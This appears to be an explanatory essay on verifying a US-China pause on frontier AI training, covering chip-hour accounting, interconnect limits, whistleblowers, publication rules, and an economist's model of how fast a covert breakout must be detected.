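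Inspectors could instead account for the chips' time. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. They then check that the unexplained hours are too few for a prohibited training run. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. Over a year, they would have to account for more than 99%.

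Sampling helps because a large violation would require many false entries. If inspectors rerun 1% of jobs at random, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one false entry when there are 100, and about a 95% chance when there are 300. But the jobs contain company and perhaps military secrets, so inspectors would need to rerun them in a computing center that both governments trust, and Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order".

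Slowing the connections between groups of chips might be easier, and would hinder training but not existing services. For example, 128 chips could have fast links with each other but only a slow connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the code, though newer training methods might get around it.

A third option is to attach a secure processor to each chip to record or limit what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

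David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concluded on 1 December that workload verification tools are still not ready. David, who does not claim to be an expert, thinks that pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Workload checks would then allow the data centers to reopen. In David's view, better tools would mainly make a pause less disruptive, since governments could start one without them if they were willing to lose the services the data centers provide.

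People may be the best source on undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well for checking a wide range of claims, and countries have used them before. Investigators exposed the illegal use of CFC-11 within 40 days just by asking foam makers. A secret state laboratory would be harder to expose this way, because its staff might believe in the work or fear prison, and the government could keep the best-informed staff away from inspectors.

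### Research that needs few chips

A researcher with a new training method may need only a few hundred chips to test it, or none at first. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader argued that Plan A does too little about this. If researchers can share ideas freely, someone might publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and counting chips in data centers would then be of little use.

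Another reader replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, restricting chips also slows most of the research. The other 10% is hard to be confident about, because the worry is about a kind of method nobody has found yet.

Plan A relies on making research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the reason in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". If every laboratory had to publish its methods and results, outsiders could notice a dangerous line of work early. Inspectors could also compare a laboratory's publications with what its staff told them and ask about any gaps.

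Publishing a dangerous discovery tells everyone how to repeat it. The reader who objected to Plan A would restrict the knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. A member of the AI Futures Project was open to stricter limits if governments wanted them, but thought restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

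Rules on publication could take effect quickly, but nobody has a reliable way to check what a small team is thinking about. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, discusses the general difficulty of proving that something does not exist. A government that shows inspectors a data center still cannot prove to them that it has no secret research group. Interviews would probably be the best check, but a careful government could defeat them for a while.

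### How soon a breach must come to light

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time a country would have to respond. In Gan's main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both pause, but the follower secretly resumes, attempting a *breakout* to gain a decisive advantage before the leader reacts.

Let $D$ be the detection delay, $\ell$ the time the leader needs to restart development, and $T_{\text{catch}}$ the time the follower needs to reach the leader's paused level. If the pause is not about to end anyway, the leader keeps its lead only if

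$$D + \ell < T_{\text{catch}}.$$

Gan calls $\ell$ the "implementation delay". This is the time from when a country discovers a breach to when its own research is running again. Unlike implementation lag, it does not include the time either country takes to stop when the pause begins.

The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, although it starts six months behind. It initially gets 81% of its progress from *diffusion*, the spread of methods from the leader. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own slower research.

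That time shrinks as the pause goes on. Companies keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. It therefore quadruples every year, which doubles the pace of research. A follower that waits 12 months before cheating starts with the same AI it had when the pause began but can do research twice as fast.

| Month of the pause when cheating begins | Follower's catch-up time |
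|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months |
| 18 | 7.10 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months |

Suppose inspectors take eight months to find a breach and the leader needs two more to restart. This is fast enough at the beginning of the pause, with two months to spare. With the same delay a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before the leader could restart.

### Where the 6.89 months come from

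A country also has to prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it. Gan scores the outcomes the same way for both countries. If both pause, each gets 2.5, and if both race, each gets 1.0. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6.

Suppose monitoring of strength $m$ would uncover a secret program $m$ times a month on average, and the rival must find the breach within a response window of $w$ months. The critical window follows in four steps:

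1. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery during the window is $e^{-mw}$.
2. Cheating is not worthwhile if its expected value is at most 2.5, so $3.2e^{-mw} + 1.0(1 - e^{-mw}) \leq 2.5$. This requires $mw \geq \ln(2.2/1.5) \approx 0.383$.
3. Monitoring costs each country $27m$. Each gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than $m = 1.5/27 \approx 0.0556$.
4. The window must therefore be at least $0.383/0.0556 \approx 6.89$ months.

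If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. With an immediate restart, the last date at which Gan's agreement can hold is month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If restarting takes one month, catch-up time must be at least 7.89 months, and the last date is month 14.8. With a two-month restart, it is month 10.9. A laboratory that kept its staff and equipment ready could therefore prolong the pause, although its rival might see the preparations as a sign that it planned to cheat.

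In this example, the weakest monitoring that deters cheating at the start of the pause would take 31 months on average to find a secret program, and has only a 32% chance of finding one within the 12-month window. This is enough in the model because a country that gets caught loses so much, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

A government might want to lower the chance of a successful breakout to 10% at the start, which would require $m = \ln(10)/12 \approx 0.19$. That would cost 5.2 on Gan's scale, more than three times what each country gains from the agreement. Monitoring would have to be much cheaper before an agreement could protect a country from a determined cheat as well as discourage an undecided one.

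### What changes the deadline

| Change to Gan's example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
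| Follower has as much computing power, but is still six months behind | It can't start |

Halving the cost of monitoring helps so much because the countries can buy twice as much, which shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. The agreement then lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36. After that, a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

The agreement could survive less delay if the rivals were closer in capability. A follower with the leader's computing power could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries were equally capable, one that cheated would take the lead immediately, so an agreement could work only if a brief lead gave no decisive advantage. If a decisive advantage required a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, Gan finds that the agreement could last until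 month 12.4.

This creates a problem for Plan A, because publishing all research and letting dozens of companies catch up would make the two countries more alike. By 2035, neither might have much of a lead to protect. The pause is also supposed to last 60 months, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. Plan A's answer is mutual destruction of computers, which could work faster than restarting research and would also slow the side that cheated. But it would only reach computers whose location the other side knew.

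Stopping the growth of computing power would help more directly. The deadline in Gan's model exists because new chips keep making a secret program faster. If neither country added computing power, even in secret, catch-up time would stay at 12 months or a little more throughout the pause. The draft treaty would allow a cap on chip production, whereas computing power is expected to keep growing under Plan A.

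### If one country stops late

In Gan's example, both countries stop at the same moment. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, applies its model to a follower that joins the pause late.

If the leader stops on time and the follower stops completely three months late, the follower could later resume and catch up in nine months instead of 12. Each month of lateness therefore shortens the initial window by one month. Since the window must be at least 6.89 months, the follower can be at most $12 - 6.89 \approx 5.1$ months late. This limit falls to about 4.1 months if restarting takes one month, and to about 3.1 if it takes two.

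Lateness also brings the end of the agreement closer. Solving Gan's equations for the smaller gap gives these dates, counted from when the leader stopped:

| Months the follower is late | Catch-up time when it stops | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 18.9 |
| 1 | 11 months | About 16.5 |
| 2 | 10 months | About 14 |
| 3 | 9 months | About 11.4 |
| 4 | 8 months | About 8.5 |
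| 5 | 7 months | About 5.5 |

Each month of delay at the start thus takes two and a half to three months off the end. If a follower trained in secret during the 120 days the draft treaty allows for registering chips, it would use up nearly four months of the margin. Correcting the CFC-11 breach took six or seven years, far longer than any window in Gan's model.

The calculation assumes that the leader waits the full five months. Its government would probably notice within weeks that the follower's large data centers were still running, and it might restart long before then. The practical limit could therefore depend more on how long the leader's government would tolerate the delay than on the follower's research progress. If the leader were the one to stop late, its lead would grow. That would give it more time to respond to a breakout but make the follower less willing to join.

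### How far to trust the model

The values of 2.5, 3.2, 1.0 and 0.6 and the cost of monitoring all come from numbers that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence shows how much a government would value control over the future, or how much it would pay to detect cheating. The general result is more reliable than the dates because, in Gan's model, catch-up time falls whenever the follower's research capacity grows.

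Gan's simulations give an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3% if they complete a 36-month pause, compared with the 40% and 10% used in the main example. With the simulated risks, the leader would find racing so dangerous that it would keep waiting rather than respond if the follower cheated. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating during the first six months. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

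Gan also assumes that even a temporary loss of the lead is decisive. In the calibrated model, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's paused level, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Unless a country could use a temporary lead quickly, for example to disable its rival's computers, a late stop would be less dangerous than the table suggests.

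In the model, both countries know how capable each other's AI is, and inspectors never raise a false alarm. Both conditions are unlikely in practice. American officials might think China was six months behind when it was two months behind, and would greatly overestimate how long they had to respond. A false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, much as an artillery battery that stopped firing late could end an armistice.

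The agreement would also cover only two countries. A third could copy the leader's methods and advance during the pause, so the United States and China would have to monitor it and agree on how to respond. This would be easier if they controlled the supply of chips, but hard if the third country already had large data centers.

### The cost of a month when AI speeds up research

A month's delay matters more when AI is improving faster. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't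 fully check the estimate.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) looks at how well OpenAI's base models predict the company's own code. By that measure, progress since early 2026 has been about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. As Kaplan's criticism of OpenAI's proposed limit implies, the models' usefulness did not necessarily grow seven times faster.

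On METR's estimate for Anthropic, a developer that stopped a month late would make about as much progress as it once made in two months. How this affects Gan's window depends on who speeds up and when. If the leader's research also ran faster before the pause, a six-month lead would contain more progress, and the follower might still need 12 months to catch up. When Gan doubles the length of the whole period of rapid progress but keeps the lead and the initial catch-up time the same, the last date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

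The danger is greater if the gap stays the same size and the follower's research accelerates. In Gan's model, doubling the speed of the follower's own research has the same effect as a year's growth in research capacity. The follower would catch up in 8.61 months from the start instead of 12. The margin for stopping late would fall from about five months to less than two, and the agreement could last only until about month 7. If copying also became twice as fast, solving Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 6.7 months, and the agreement could not start. Such acceleration is plausible because a pause on training would not stop a cheating laboratory from using its existing models to do research.

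The effect of a delay also depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. In Gan's fast scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing scientists. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only three, so a month of delay in the second half allows about five times as much progress on average. In Gan's example, the pause begins at the start of the 18 months. Under Plan A, it would begin near the end, although the plan's rules are meant to make progress much slower by then.

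*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives a related reason to act early. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates its own research. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough to let them stop later.

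### Whether the checks would be good enough

The argument that verification is feasible relies mainly on the hardware being concentrated. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare. It also estimates that monitoring equipment would initially cost several billion dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center, which is little compared with what the companies already spend. Scher and Thiergart also think governments could verify many agreements very soon if necessary, given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries.

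Several weak checks can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If chip records, satellites and interviews each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a secret program within the window, their combined chance would be 66%. But the three checks might tend to fail together, because a government able to falsify its chip records could probably also hide a building and choose a loyal staff.

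The argument that verification would come too late is based on the tools that are missing. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. Workload checks were still not ready in December 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that their preferred way of slowing AI will be impossible without preparation now. They want governments to speed up work on verification, although they are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm. Preparing makes sense despite that doubt, because a government that builds the tools can still decide not to pause.

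Another objection is that the checks could reveal too much. The Oxford report describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, since information that reassures a rival can also help it. An inspector who learns how a data center works may learn how to attack it or copy the models inside. Under Plan A, each government would go further and give its rival the ability to destroy its most advanced computers. Semafor likened the plan's political premise to a fairy tale. A government might reasonably accept a camera in the building but refuse to let a rival destroy its computers.

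At present, a complete shutdown of large data centers would be the easiest pause to verify. Inspectors and satellites could probably confirm most of it within weeks, well inside Gan's initial 12 months, but people would lose the data centers' services. A pause that kept those services running would be much less disruptive, but the two countries could not yet check it well enough to rely on it. Neither kind of pause would reliably expose a small research group, and if that group found a much more efficient way to train AI, both governments could have far less time left to respond than they thought.
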